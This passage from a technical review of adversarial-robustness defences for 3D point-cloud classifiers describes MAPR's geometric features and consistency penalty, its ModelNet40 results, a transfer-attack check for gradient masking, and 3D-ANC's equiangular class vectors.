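MAPR, the method of Alonso and colleagues, gives each point 17 extra numbers. One is the distance from the point to a weighted average of its 20 nearest neighbours. This distance is close to zero on a flat surface. The other 16 come from repeating the averaging one, two, four and eight times, with each version supplying three smoothed coordinates and a measure of local density.

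The penalty for inconsistent predictions is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{D(p,\, q)}{\lVert \Phi(X) - \Phi(X') \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $X'$ is the slightly rotated and jittered copy of the cloud $X$, $p$ and $q$ are the two predictions, $D$ measures how much they differ, $\Phi$ is the table of extra numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is largest when the prediction changes but the surface hardly does. This is only approximate, because 12 of the 17 numbers are smoothed coordinates, which change when the object rotates.

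On ModelNet40, DGCNN with standard training averaged 45.6% accuracy over eight attacks. Adding only the extra numbers gave 44.1%, and adding only the penalty gave 52.7%. MAPR, which combines the two, reached 65.7%, close to adversarial training's 66.0%. On the other four networks, MAPR beat adversarial training by 2.6 to 20.8 points. The pattern was similar on real scans, but the gains were smaller.

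Alonso and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, which averages the gradients of several other networks, and the result gives reason for caution. A direct attack should normally do more damage than a transferred one.

| Training | DGCNN, direct l∞ PGD | DGCNN, transfer attack | PointMLP, direct l∞ PGD | PointMLP, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.5% | 39.2% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
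| Adversarial | 42.6% | 50.9% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| MAPR | 50.2% | 47.2% | 55.8% | 50.9% |

With standard and adversarial training, the direct attack lowers accuracy more than the transfer attack on both networks, as expected. With MAPR, the transfer attack lowers it more, which suggests that MAPR makes the network's own gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the network's underlying weaknesses. The test isn't conclusive, because the transfer attack was stronger on the other three networks even after standard training. The transfer attack may have had a larger budget, or 20 steps may have been too few for the direct attack.

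Nothing prevents a developer from adding MAPR's penalty to PGD training, but the study doesn't test the combination.

### 3D-ANC

In 3D-ANC, Huang, Li and colleagues set the equal angles between the class vectors as wide as possible. For $K$ classes with vectors of length 1, this means

$$m_i \cdot m_j = -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Aligning each cloud's features with its class vector is difficult on ModelNet40 because class sizes vary widely, with about 900 chairs but fewer than a tenth as many bowls, and some classes look nearly alike, such as night stands and dressers. 3D-ANC therefore lets the vectors rotate together during training, which keeps the angles between them, and adds a loss that pushes similar classes apart.

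With 40 classes, the widest possible angle is only 91.5 degrees. Random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are already close to 90 degrees apart, so the angle can't explain DGCNN's gain of almost 54 points under attack. If the gain is real, it must come mainly from clouds of the same class having more similar features. The best competing defence in the study averaged 46.9%. Since the adversarial baseline was weak, a more informative test would train the same fixed final layer with PGD-7 and compare it with an ordinary final layer under PGD-200.
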